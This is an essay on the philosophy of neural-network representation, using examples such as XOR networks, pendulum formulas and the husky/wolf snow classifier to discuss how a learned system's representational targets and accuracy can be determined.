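# What a learned AI system represents, and why its intermediate sub-tasks are hard to identify

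## The final task, the steps towards it, and the problem they raise

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them a little at a time until the program's outputs come close to the ones its developers want. The network's *final task* is the job the developers choose and score it on, such as predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, or the next word of a text from the words before it.

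A network may have to solve other problems before it can do its final task. For example, a network that predicts protein shapes may have to work out which parts of the molecule lie close together, and one that predicts the next word may have to work out whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. A *sub-task* is an intermediate problem whose solution the network computes and then uses to do the final task.

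The developers know the final task exactly because they wrote it down, but they mostly have to guess at the sub-tasks. A good score on the final task does not help them much. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, many different algorithms can do the same task, so a network's success does not show which one it uses.

So it is not always obvious what a network has learned to represent. Scientists who use these programs often explain a run of good predictions by saying that the program accurately represents the protein or the atmosphere. They may well be right. But if the program reaches its answer through several sub-tasks, several things inside it could be representations, perhaps each of something different, and a claim of accuracy is hard to check without some idea of what they represent.

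### How training works

The simplest networks to describe are feedforward networks, in which information flows only from input to output. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines one as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where each function takes a list of numbers and returns another. Each function is a layer. The last is the output layer, and the ones before it are hidden layers. Each position in a layer's output list is a unit, and its value for a particular input is its activation.

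To compute an activation, the program multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. A common choice of function changes negative totals to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the non-linearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Training determines the weights and biases.

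Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure that made it practical to train hidden layers. It begins with a forward pass, in which the program takes an input and computes each layer's activations in turn until it reaches the output. The next step compares the output with the desired one. Over a whole set of examples the error is

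E = ½ Σ_c Σ_j (y_jc − d_jc)²

where c runs over the examples, j runs over the output units, y is the activation that an output unit actually had and d is the one it should have had. A backward pass then works down from the output layer, using the chain rule of calculus, and finds for every weight in the network how much E would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers E. The program repeats all this many times.

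The sum over j covers only output units. No term in E compares a hidden unit's activation with a correct value, because nobody has supplied one. Training also adjusts the weights leading into hidden units, but only according to those units' effect on the output. Rumelhart and colleagues define hidden units as units whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task", and they add that deciding when such a unit should be active amounts to deciding what it should represent.

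Newer training objectives still score the network's output. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, list the objectives used to train today's large models, including predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and filling in missing patches of an image.

### What the error signal leaves open

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much the intermediate steps can vary. The "exclusive or" task has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Another textbook chapter, *Deep Feedforward Networks*, solves it with two hidden units. One unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), which counts the ones. The other computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output layer subtracts twice the second number from the count.

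A different pair of hidden units works equally well. One computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is 1 only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The other computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), which is 1 only in the reverse case. The output layer then adds the two.

| Inputs | Correct output | Network A: how many ones | Network A: both are ones | Network B: only the first is one | Network B: only the second is one |
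|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks have zero error on all four possible inputs, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart. Network A's hidden layer has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so nothing later in the network could recover which input was the 1. Network B's hidden layer distinguishes those two cases but has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that training could arrive at other solutions equivalent to its own, and that the starting values of the weights affect which solution it reaches. Training would not usually produce clean whole-number values like these, according to the same paper.

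With a richer task, the hidden units sometimes track features that a person would recognise. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and 24 people in total. The input was a person and a relationship (Colin, has-aunt), and the desired output was whoever stood in that relationship to the person. Each person had a separate input unit, so the coding did not indicate Colin's nationality or his age relative to anyone else. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 possible facts, the researchers examined the six hidden units that received the person's identity. One mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked the person's generation, and another tracked their branch of the family. The network also got the four held-out facts right.

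The researchers hadn't asked the network for nationality, generation or branch, but these features are useful. An aunt belongs to the same tree as her nephew and usually to the generation above, so a network that represents Colin's tree and generation has already ruled out most of the 24 candidates for his aunt. It seems fair to call working out Colin's generation a sub-task. Still, the labels are the researchers' interpretation of a diagram of the weights. They made the diagram easier to read by shrinking every weight slightly after each change, so that large weights would survive only where they reduced the error. Even though the network was small enough for its weights to fit on a printed page, they offered no label for the other three units in the group.

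Developers can specify some of what a network represents internally by adding training signals. The doctoral thesis *Learning Internal Representations* (2019) describes one way to do this. A shared network f turns the input into a list of numbers, and several output networks g₁, g₂, … each use that list to perform a different task. The error on task i passes back through gᵢ and then through f, so training adjusts the weights of f for all the tasks at once. A developer who wants the list to encode a particular quantity, such as the distance between two parts of a molecule, can add an output network that predicts it and include that network's error in training.

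A good score on the added task shows only that the distances can be computed from the shared layer. The output network for the final task may not use them, and if it doesn't, computing them is not a sub-task of the final task. Adding the task also leaves unspecified what else the shared layer carries.

### A map and its town

The word "representation" covers several things, which a printed map of a small town can illustrate. The ink on the paper is the *vehicle*, the physical item that does the representing (in a computer it may be a mathematical item, such as a list of activations). The *content* is the way the vehicle represents things as being, for instance that the bridge is north of the church. The *target* is what the map is supposed to be about and should be judged against, which is this town. *Representational accuracy* is the degree to which the content fits the target, so the map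 is accurate on that point if the town's bridge is north of its church.

Any of these can change while others stay the same. If we reprint the map in blue, the vehicle changes but the content doesn't. If we move the church symbol to the far side of the bridge, the content changes but the target is still this town, so the map is now wrong about it. If we compare the original map with the next town along the river, where the bridge lies south of the church, the map will look wrong, but only because we chose the wrong town. This mistake is called *target misidentification*, and it happens with scientific models too. For example, a simple model of a pendulum can look like a failure if someone takes it for a model of a particular clock.

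In a network, a vehicle might be the activation of one unit or a pattern of activation across many units. For the second hidden unit of network A, the most natural reading is that the vehicle is the unit's activation, the content of a non-zero activation is that both inputs are 1, and the target is the pair of inputs the network has just received. If a hardware fault switched the unit on when the inputs were 0 and 1, the representation would be inaccurate.

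People who study the insides of networks often use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers in the field, where a feature is sometimes part of the network, such as a curve detector, and sometimes part of the picture, such as a dog's snout. The essay recommends using the philosophers' distinction between vehicle and content to avoid this confusion, as do Williams and colleagues. However, it treats the territory itself as the content of a map. This causes no trouble when the map is right, but if the map puts the church in the wrong place, its content matches no arrangement in the town. The map is still wrong about the town, so we need a separate word for the town. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of such misrepresentation among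 its conditions for something to count as a representation.

### Representation, target and accuracy as separate questions

Whether the network represents anything depends on what counts as a representation. In the loose sense common in machine learning, any pattern of activations between input and output counts, so every network with a hidden layer trivially has representations. Philosophers usually require more. For Williams and colleagues, a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry content about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Landau and Keren similarly hold that tracking some feature of the world is usually not enough, because an internal state must also play the right role in the system. *Explaining AI’s successes* (2026), which takes the weather-forecasting system GraphCast as its example, leaves the question open. It argues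 only that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", things that would be representations if they were about something. The paper presents this as weaker and more plausible than its authors' earlier claim about representations proper.

We can know that something is a representation without knowing its target. An archaeologist may be sure that the scratches on a tablet are a map and have no idea which valley they show. The philosopher Richmond, writing about the brain, likewise asks both what makes some neural activity a representation and what makes it represent what it does.

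To check whether a network's representation is accurate, we need some idea of what it represents, just as the archaeologist needs some idea of which valley to check the tablet against. How much of an idea we need is disputed. Suppose a visitor has walked round a town for a week using a map whose legend she can't read, and has never got lost. She has decent grounds for thinking the map is accurate about the streets, even if she can't tell whether the dotted lines are footpaths or parish boundaries. The case for trusting successful networks in a similar way borrows from the "no miracles" argument in the philosophy of science, which holds that a long run of successful predictions would be a miracle if nothing behind them were right.

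Before anyone makes strong claims about what large models represent, Landau and Keren want researchers to identify the particular vehicles, explain how those vehicles contribute to success and failure at the task, and account for their causal role in the processing. They are objecting to the very strong claim that different models are converging on the structure of reality itself, not to the everyday engineering use of "representation". So the disagreement may be narrower than it looks. The claim that a network is broadly accurate about protein shapes requires only a rough idea of the target, and a good record of prediction is real evidence for it. But before claiming that one layer inside the network gets the distances right, someone has to show that the layer represents distances.

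## Why accuracy depends on the target

A pendulum clock shows how a verdict on accuracy can change when only the target changes. The standard formula for a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing across and back, is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity. The formula describes a simplified pendulum. All its weight sits at the end of a weightless rod, nothing slows it down, and its swings are so narrow that their width makes no difference.

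The pendulum of a real clock might swing 2 degrees to each side, which slightly lengthens its period. The next correction to the simple formula multiplies the period by 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle from the vertical in radians. Two degrees is about 0.035 radians, so the correction is about 0.0076 per cent. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, a clock designed with the simple formula would lose about 6.6 seconds. With a swing of 20 degrees, it would lose about eleven minutes. The formula also leaves out the driving mechanism. Friction and air resistance take energy out of a real pendulum, and the clock has to replace it with small, regular pushes.

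The formula is inaccurate as a model of the clock because it gets the period slightly wrong and leaves out part of how the clock works. A model with friction and a regular push would do better. But the formula is accurate if the target is only whether a change in length or gravity makes the period longer or shorter. It correctly gives a longer period for a longer pendulum and a shorter period for stronger gravity, so a clockmaker can safely use it to decide whether to raise or lower the weight on a clock that runs slow.

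Which of two models is better can depend on the target. Someone who doesn't know the physics might guess that the period is proportional to the length, T = kL/g, and find the constant k by timing this one clock. The guess would then match the clock's period, while the textbook formula is off by 6.6 seconds a day. It would also correctly imply that the period increases with length and decreases with gravity. But it would imply that a pendulum four times as long has four times the period, when the period only doubles, so the textbook formula is better about how the period depends on length.

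*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair of imaginary systems, which predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and is right on 83 per cent of a test. The other calculates d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and is right on 76 per cent. The table scores higher, but it has no answer for a time that isn't in it, and it contains no rule relating distance to time. The paper recommends specifying the system and the target before arguing about how well the system has grasped the target. Its subject is what it takes for a machine to understand something, but the advice also applies to accuracy.

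### Error as a mismatch

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, the philosopher Cummins (1996) built a theory of error on the difference between content and target. His main example is a chess program that stores a board position as a grid with one entry for each square. In an endgame, a look-ahead routine checks whether a short sequence of moves would end in stalemate (a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check). The routine needs a grid of the position after those moves, but it builds a grid of a different position, which is a stalemate, so the program rejects a king move on false grounds.

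The grid's content is the position it shows, and its target is the position the moves would lead to. The error is the mismatch between the two. The same grid would be correct if the program had built it to record the current state of the board and the game stood at the position shown.

Cummins holds that a representation's target is determined by its job. A chess program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, and every routine that looks it up treats the grid stored there as the current position. The target is therefore the current position, even when the grid shows something else. If the target were the position the grid showed, the program could never be wrong about the board, and we could no longer explain why it rejected the king move. As Cummins puts it, "Error lives in the gap between target and content", so whatever determines the target has to be independent of the content.

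A representation can be true and still be an error. Cummins imagines a student who has learned that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that the same goes for pronounceable non-words. In an exam, the student has to choose the best description of this effect, but remembers only the first fact and picks the answer that mentions only words. That answer is true, but it isn't the best description. Something similar could happen in a network. A layer in a protein predictor might correctly track how far apart two parts of the molecule are along the chain, while later layers use that number as their distance in space. The layer would then be in error even though its values were true of the chain.

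Accuracy comes in degrees, but *More about Error*, a later chapter of the same book, warns against measuring it by how useful a representation is. A large error can be harmless, since someone who confuses mass with weight can still tell which of two nearby objects has more mass, while a small error can be fatal, as it is for some people who pick wild mushrooms. A field mouse may be better off with a fast visual system that mistakes many crows for hawks than with a slower, more accurate one. The chess program could even win a game because it misrepresented a position and so rejected a move that would have lost. Training directly rewards a network for usefulness on the final task. The network's inner representations may well be accurate too, but their usefulness doesn't establish that.

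The chapter also distinguishes avoidable errors from "forced errors", which a system makes because it has no way of representing the target correctly. The pendulum formula has no term for the width of the swing, so it must give the same period for 2 degrees and for 20. The hidden layer of network A, the exclusive-or network that counts the ones, also makes forced errors if its target is which input is the 1. If the target is how many inputs are 1, the same activations are right every time. The output layer subtracts from the count to reach the answer, which is a decent reason to prefer the count as the target, but the layer's accuracy alone would be a bad reason.

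To judge whether a representation is accurate, we need to know how to read the vehicle as well as what the target is. On Cummins's theory, a representation represents anything that shares its structure. Millikan (2000), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, objects that it is very easy for two things to share a structure if we may choose afterwards which parts correspond to which. With a suitable rule for reading it, the grid in the chess program could correctly represent any position on the board. She thinks the right rule is the one that evolution or learning has equipped the rest of the system to use. I think her objection reveals a serious gap in Cummins's account, but isn't a reason to drop his distinction between content and target.

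### Toy models and trained networks

Networks built for science usually have a target, such as skin cancer or the weather. The philosopher Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023), asks whether the networks represent those targets. On one common view, a model represents something only if it is similar enough to it. Networks don't seem similar enough, because their calculations match no process in the target and they often exploit loose correlations instead of causes. Sullivan replies that scientists already learn from "toy models", which are extremely simple and heavily idealized. She argues that a trained network works in much the same way, even though it is complex.

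Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated cities. It puts people on a checkerboard and lets them move until a certain percentage of their neighbours are like themselves, and the board ends up segregated. Moving costs nothing, any empty square is available, and there is no institutional racism. No real city meets these conditions, so on the similarity view it is hard to see how the model could represent one.

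Sullivan draws on the philosopher James Nguyen's *It's Not a Game* (2020), which explains how a toy model can be accurate. On Nguyen's account, a model needs a key, like a map's legend, that turns facts about the model into claims about the target. The model is accurate if those claims are true. The key for Schelling's model turns "the board always segregates" into the claim that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have even a weak preference about their neighbours' race. This claim is weaker and less specific than "every city always segregates". Similarly, the directional reading of the pendulum formula drops the exact period and keeps the direction of change.

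Nguyen also compares an ordinary photograph of Barack Obama with a colour-inverted one. The inverted photograph looks less like him, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it. Sullivan applies this to a well-known network that classifies photographs of moles. Its developers resize each photograph to 299 by 299 pixels and feed it in as a grid of colour values. She argues that this makes the input less similar to a mole but, given the right key, no less representative of one. The comparison is imperfect because inverting colours loses no information, while shrinking a photograph can lose details that no key will recover. The loss matters only if those details are relevant to the target.

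An interpretability method, a technique for working out what drives a network's outputs, first picks out the features that mattered most to this network, such as certain differences in pigmentation. The key then turns this into a cautious claim, for instance that those differences may indicate melanoma. Sullivan accepts that the right key may be unknown, that the interpretability method is itself an idealized model and can mislead, and that some of a network's inner parts may represent nothing.

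Sullivan's answer is a good one to anyone who thinks that networks can't represent because they look nothing like their targets. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, reaches a similar conclusion, while Kieval, in *Representation Learning without Representationalism* (2025), offers an account that doesn't rely on representation. But Sullivan's answer is less helpful for working out what a particular network represents, because that depends heavily on the key, which a person has to supply.

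On some accounts, modellers make a model represent its target by interpreting it. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that people who use generic neural networks don't do this. Less demanding accounts, which require only that people can reason from the model to the target, work better for these networks but risk making such reasoning trivial. As a remedy, the paper proposes looking to constraints that designers build into a network's architecture for theoretical reasons.

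Sullivan says that readers who reject Nguyen's account can leave representation aside and ask whether the network's idealizations fail. She doesn't offer a full account of failure, but she mentions the idea that an idealization is harmless if it distorts only things that make no difference. The pendulum suggests that this test still depends on the target. We can ignore friction when explaining how a pendulum's length affects its period, because it makes very little difference there, but not when explaining why a pendulum clock stops if nobody winds it.

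### Targets picked to fit

We can make any model accurate if we choose its target after seeing what it gets right. A clock that stopped at ten past four is useless for telling the present time, but it perfectly records when it stopped. Similarly, the pendulum formula miscopied with 3π in place of 2π is exactly right about simple pendulums where gravity is four-ninths as strong.

The same trick works inside a network. Suppose a unit becomes active for horses and also for cows seen at night. We could describe it as representing horses and making mistakes in the dark, or as representing "horse or cow at night" and making no mistakes. If we always choose the second kind of description, no unit will ever misrepresent anything. In the LessWrong discussion *misrepresentation as a barrier for interp*, one contributor suggests checking what the system predicts next. If it confidently predicts that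 a torch will reveal a horse, it was wrong about the cow. If it gives even odds to brown fur and to black-and-white patches, the wider description may be right.

It is sometimes reasonable to treat a stopped clock as a record of when it stopped. After an earthquake, an investigator might use stopped clocks to work out when the shock reached each building. She has a reason to read the clocks this way, because the shock stopped them. A clock could also be wrong about that moment, for instance if it was already running slow or somebody has since moved the hands. Similarly, a target is a fair test of a model only if there is a reason to choose it besides the model's accuracy on it, and the model could get it wrong.

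Grounds for choosing a target are independent in this sense if they would still hold had the model done badly. The chess program's look-ahead routine uses its grid as the position after the moves, whatever position the grid shows. If an onlooker declared that the target was the position shown, the grid would count as accurate, but the program would still reject the king move. Or suppose the skin classifier turned out to respond to the rulers that dermatologists lay beside moles that worry them. Its developers could protect its record by saying that its target had always been the dermatologists' suspicions. But they built and tested it to detect melanoma, and that remains true even if it detects melanoma poorly.

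Some targets are easier to get wrong than others. The claim that longer pendulums swing more slowly could have been false, and a formula with L and g swapped would get it wrong. But the crude guess T = kL/g gets it right, as does the correct formula, T = 2π√(L/g). They differ on how much the period grows with length. Accuracy about an undemanding target is therefore real but counts for little. Similarly, the claim that certain features "may indicate" melanoma would be more informative if it included how often they do.

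Even when a model could have failed to match a target, a researcher may have no reason for choosing that target apart from the match itself. Suppose she compares one unit's activations with 300 quantities, each of which has a 1 per cent chance of matching closely by luck. If those chances are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one match even when the unit tracks none of the 300. Any of the quantities could have failed to match, but she has no other reason to choose the one that did. She can still treat the match as a guess and test it on new inputs, preferably ones where it and its rivals would give different results.

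Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing a claim to fit the evidence, which is also reasonable. If we have only seen a system predict falls in a vacuum, we shouldn't credit it with understanding falling objects in general. Narrowing a claim this way is different from picking a target to suit the model. We can report that the formula works well for narrow swings without claiming that it was only ever about narrow swings and so has made no errors. That second claim is about the formula's target, and it needs its own support, such as the assumption of narrow swings in the formula's derivation.

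A claim about what part of a system represents, its target, is easiest to support when somebody designed that part. In a chess program, a reader of the code can find the variable called CURRENT_POSITION and see which routines look it up. Nobody named the hidden units of a trained network, so the grounds for assigning them a target have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from how training shaped them or how later layers use them. Philosophers disagree about which of these determines the target.

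## What could fix a learned system's target

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It is a good test case here because its fault is simple and deliberate. They chose the 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a pale background near the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

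The fault was easy to miss. The researchers showed 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning ten of the classifier's answers. All were right except those for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 suggested that it might be using snow. After the researchers showed them which parts of the photographs had most affected the answers, only three students still trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

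Whether this classifier is wrong to answer "wolf" for a husky in snow depends on its target. The answer is wrong if the target is the kind of animal in the photograph, but right if the target is whether there is snow, or only whether the lower part of the picture is pale. For a husky on white sand, "wolf" would be right only if the target is paleness. The last row of this table assumes that white sand would affect the classifier as other pale backgrounds did.

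| Photograph | Answer | As a report on the animal | As a report on snow | As a report on a pale lower area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | "wolf" | right | right | right |
| Husky on dark grass | "husky" | right | right | right |
| Husky in snow | "wolf" | wrong | right | right |
| Husky on white sand | "wolf" | wrong | wrong | right |

Most theories that could determine a learned system's target come from the philosophy of mind, and they were developed to explain content more than targets. Cummins would want a separate explanation of each. But if we knew that the classifier's answer means "this is a wolf" and not "there is snow here", we would also know to check it against the animal. So for this classifier, a theory of content would provide most of what we need to identify the target.

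### The people who use it

Users may decide what a learned system represents. The philosopher Ronald Giere held that a model represents something only because scientists intend it to. Any model resembles countless things in some respect, so somebody has to specify which resemblances matter. Resemblance alone also isn't enough for representation, since a sitter resembles their portrait but doesn't represent it. Mauricio Suárez requires instead that a model allow competent and informed people to draw conclusions about its target.

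On either view, the classifier's target is the kind of animal, because its makers set it up to sort animals. It is therefore wrong about the husky in snow. This reason for choosing the target doesn't depend on how well the classifier performs. If a ski resort used the same program to search its archive for snowy pictures, the program would be right about the husky. It seems sensible for a tool's target to depend on what people use it for.

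This answer is harder to apply to the inside of a network, where nobody has interpreted the activations. Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, argues that without a human interpreter, talk of a network's internal representations is at best metaphorical. If he is right, a hidden layer can't literally be accurate or inaccurate until somebody gives it a meaning.

But many philosophers think that the activity in a frog's brain represents things, even though normally nobody reads that activity either. Giere used intentions to pick out the resemblances that matter and to give representation a direction. Something else might do both. Causation has a direction, for example, since snow in a photograph affects the activations and the activations don't affect the snow. Philosophers call a theory of content *naturalistic* if it explains content through causes, history or use, without relying on anyone's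 interpretation.

### The training objective

The training objective looks like an obvious place to find the target, since the developers wrote it down. The classifier's final stage is a logistic regression, which multiplies each of a list of numbers describing the photograph by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The usual error for such a model is

E = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

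where i runs over the 20 photographs, yᵢ is 1 if the label on photograph i is "wolf" and 0 if it is "husky", and pᵢ is the probability of "wolf" that the model gives.

Let sᵢ be 1 if photograph i shows snow and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers chose the photographs so that yᵢ = sᵢ for every photograph. Replacing y with s leaves E the same, whatever the weights are. So someone who wanted a snow detector and trained on these photographs from the same starting weights would have made the same adjustments at every step and ended up with an identical program.

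The formula therefore doesn't determine whether the target is the animal or the snow. Saying that the objective concerns wolves because the labelers were thinking of wolves would again rely on people's intentions. The objective does rule some things out. For instance, whether the animal faces left is a poor candidate unless it happened to match the labels.

Information theory offers a more general version of the same idea. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one ideal in machine learning, a hidden layer that keeps all the information in the input that is relevant to the task and discards the rest. Information is relevant if it helps to predict the label. A variable is a nuisance if it affects the photograph but carries no information about the label (their mutual information is zero), and a good layer should ignore it. There is experimental evidence that penalising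 a layer during training for keeping surplus information makes it less sensitive to nuisances, such as an object that blocks part of the view.

In the 20 photographs, however, snow predicts the label perfectly, so by this measure it is as relevant as anything could be. If wolves and huskies appeared in snow equally often in the collection, snow would be a nuisance, even though the network would be the same. Somebody therefore has to choose the collection of photographs that defines the task before we can use the measure to determine what is relevant. Baker and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls doesn't matter if the rat's task is to get through the maze, but if its task is to find food, the texture may show where the rat could climb out.

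### What it covaries with

On the simplest naturalistic theory, an internal state represents whatever it reliably occurs with, or *covaries* with, as smoke does with fire. The 60 further photographs suggest that the answer "wolf" covaries best with a pale area at the bottom of the picture. On this theory, then, "wolf" represents that pale area, and the classifier is right to answer "wolf" for the husky in snow.

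On this theory, however, the classifier could hardly be wrong about anything, because whatever else led it to answer "wolf" would become part of what "wolf" represents, as in the earlier case of "horse or cow at night". Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Baker and colleagues illustrate it with someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and at first reaches left for an object on the right. Her visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, but its activity carries exactly as much information about them as before.

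Landau and Keren describe a second difficulty that Fodor raised. A chain of causes connects an object to an internal state, and the state covaries with every link. The classifier's answer covaries with snow on the ground, with the light the snow reflected into the camera, and with high pixel values in the lower rows of the image. Covariation gives us no reason to pick one of these as what the answer represents.

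Fred Dretske, who developed an early theory of this kind, proposed that a state's content depends on what the state correlates with while the system is learning. If something else triggers the state later, that is an error. Fodor objected that animals have no clear moment at which learning ends. Most trained networks do, when the developers stop changing the weights, so the proposal suits networks better than animals. It still doesn't help with the classifier, because the answer "wolf" correlated equally well with wolves and with snow throughout training.

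Fodor's own solution is to ask which causal connections depend on others. Suppose both horses and cows on dark nights cause a certain state. If the cows cause it only because they look like horses, then breaking the connection with horses would also break the connection with cows, but not the other way round, so the state represents horses. Applied to the finished classifier, this test favours snow, because wolves lead to the answer "wolf" only against a pale background, while pale backgrounds lead to that answer with or without a wolf. During training the dependence ran the other way, since snow acquired its effect only because the photographs with snow had wolf labels. Fodor sets this history aside, but other philosophers think it determines what a state represents.

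Even finding out what a state covaries with takes some care. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack points out that the main visual area of the brain responds strongly to a photograph on a computer screen, so on that evidence alone it could be a detector of scenes, of edges or of "images on computer screens". To distinguish these, neuroscientists break the image into simpler parts, or fit a statistical model that includes many features and estimates what each adds. Showing the classifier snow without a wolf would separate the effects of snow and wolves. A statistical model fitted to the 20 training photographs couldn't, because snow and wolves always appear together in them. Such a model also compares only the features it includes, so if the researchers had recorded snow but not pale backgrounds, they would have called the program a snow detector.

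### What training selected it for

*Teleological* theories of content try to allow for error by appealing to functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. A part can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin, though secreting it is still the gland's function. Similarly, an internal state could have the function of indicating a wolf and sometimes occur when no wolf is there.

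Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says the main advantage of teleosemantic theories is that they can explain error. The drawback is that what an animal is thinking now depends partly on its history. That history need not be evolutionary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who allow learning to create functions, including Justin Garson, who counts a process as selection if it keeps some things and drops others, even if nothing reproduces. Training a network differs in that the program calculates which direction to move each weight instead of trying random variants. But in both cases the parts are as they are because of what earlier versions of them did.

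The classifier has the weights it does because they raised the probability of "wolf" on photographs labeled "wolf". The conclusion that their function is to detect wolves, and that labeling a husky in snow "wolf" is an error, seems natural but depends on how we choose to describe what the weights were selected for. Philosophers usually discuss this choice with the example of a frog.

A frog flicks out its tongue at passing flies. A certain state of its visual system triggers the movement, and that state occurs whenever something small, dark and moving crosses the frog's view, including a pellet from an air gun. The state might represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. When the frog responds to a pellet, it is mistaken on the first two readings but not the third. If it responded to a poisonous fly, it would be mistaken only if the state represents food. The frog's evolutionary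 history doesn't obviously favour any of the three readings, because nearly every small, dark, moving thing its ancestors met was a fly, and nearly every fly was food.

Ruth Millikan looks at the parts of the animal that use the signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when something nourishing reached the stomach, so for her the content is food. Karen Neander looks at the part that produces the signal. The visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, as it did in the ancestors, so for her that is the content. Each applies a general principle rather than choosing an answer to suit the frog.

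A common argument for one answer uses a distinction from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. Suppose a farmer breeds from her heaviest sheep, which happen to have black faces. There is selection *of* black-faced sheep but selection *for* weight, because weight is the reason they were chosen. Similarly, one might say, evolution selected for catching food, and the smallness and darkness of the prey were incidental. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, calls this the most common reply to the problem and notes that Goode and Griffiths attacked it in a famous paper. Their objection has some force, since the frogs got their food *by* detecting small, dark, moving things, so that ability, unlike the black faces, was part of the reason for selection. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the problem to Fodor's work in 1990 and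 cites more than a dozen attempts to solve it.

The same choice arises in training. Changes to the classifier's weights lasted only if they brought its answers closer to the labels, so agreement with the label played the role that food played for the frogs. The classifier could detect a pale background, as the frog can detect small, dark movement. The classifier is wrong about the husky in snow if the content is "wolf", as reasoning like Millikan's implies, but right if the content is "pale lower area", as reasoning like Neander's implies.

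Any theory that relies on history also has an odd consequence for the two people who train identical programs, one to detect wolves and the other to detect snow. If the labels count as part of the history, the wolf program is wrong about the husky in snow and the snow program is right, although every weight is the same. Donald Davidson's Swampman, which Landau and Keren discuss, is a more extreme case. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a man. On the classical teleological theories, the copy's thoughts are about nothing because it has no past.

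This isn't necessarily an objection. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from, and that difference matters. But it means that inspecting the weights, however thoroughly, might not reveal the target without records of the training.

### Inside the network

Hidden layers are a further difficulty, because selection acts on the output. Evolution keeps or discards whole frogs, and the training error compares only final answers with labels. Training is more precise than evolution in one respect, because the backward pass computes a separate correction for each weight. But that correction does not depend on whether we describe the unit the weight feeds as detecting snow, rough texture or pale pixels, as long as these occurred together in the training data.

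The classifier's logistic regression takes as input a list of numbers from an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. The 20 photographs determined only how much weight to give each number. So if Inception's early features have functions, those functions come from its training on a different task.

Penguin flippers, which descend from wings, pose a similar problem for biologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theory in which only recent selection counts, so flippers are for swimming. But the recent selection in Inception's case, the training of the classifier, did not change the features. It selected a way of using them, so we might reasonably conclude that the features kept their old functions and acquired a new use.

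Perhaps, then, we should look at how later layers use a feature, as Landau and Keren recommend. Millikan's theory takes this approach but is awkward to apply to a chain of steps. Suppose a feature's content is whatever has to be true for the later steps to succeed. A feature that responds to pale patches helps the logistic regression succeed only if there is a wolf in the picture, so its content is "wolf". By the same reasoning, every useful feature in every layer would represent a wolf. The network would then have no intermediate targets, and we could no longer say that it identifies the animal by first identifying the background.

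Tools for studying networks can also fail to separate features that go together. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's argument about iterative null space projection, a method that repeatedly removes from a layer's activations whatever a simple classifier could use to read off a chosen property. Harding argues that the method can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from other content that is mixed up with it. On photographs like the 20, removing every trace of "wolf" would also remove "snow".

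### What explains success

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes theories based on the information a state carries from theories based on how the system uses it. He thinks most philosophers doubt that either kind is complete, and theories based only on use often leave many contents undetermined. Combining the two has therefore become more common.

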